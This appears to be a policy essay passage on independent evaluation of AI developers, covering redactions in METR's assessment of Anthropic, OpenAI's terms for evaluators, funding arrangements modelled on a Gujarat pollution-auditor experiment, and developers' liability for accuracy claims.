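All three evaluators have the right to tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. METR has already used this right. In November, it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's main conclusions about risk but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

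Critics of OpenAI's terms told NPR that evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only to staff it approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Much of this dispute wouldn't arise in a test of accuracy, because the evaluator doesn't need to read staff messages or see how OpenAI trains its models. To measure how often postage answers are wrong, it needs a random sample of real questions, the product as users receive it, the power to choose the graders, and a record of earlier failed attempts. It should test the whole product because testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, a point EconoTimes attributes to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

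Commercial secrecy is also a poor reason to redact the results. A competitor can't learn how to build a better model from a report that graders found 12 errors in 3,000 answers. Users' questions can be private, so the evaluator may have to keep them confidential, but it can still publish the counts, the definition of an error and invented examples of each kind of mistake. The developer should not be able to remove these. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would need an exception, because the evaluator has to test a new version before release and publish the result when users get it.

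Who should pay the evaluator is harder to settle. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), so Accenture may have to report bad results about a company with which it has a large commercial relationship.

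An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can help make their reports more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered.

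AI developers could copy the whole arrangement. Each would pay a fee into a common fund, and the fee would be the same whether the product passed or failed. An outside body would assign the evaluator, and a second team would regrade some of the answers. Small developers might need a discount, because otherwise only the largest companies could afford to make claims.

A developer should remain responsible for its claim even after an outside test. Anthropic says its own evaluators "do not reduce our accountability", and the same should apply to claims about accuracy. If an evaluator misses an error that harms someone, the developer may have a complaint against the evaluator, but the injured person should still be able to seek compensation from the developer that told them not to check.
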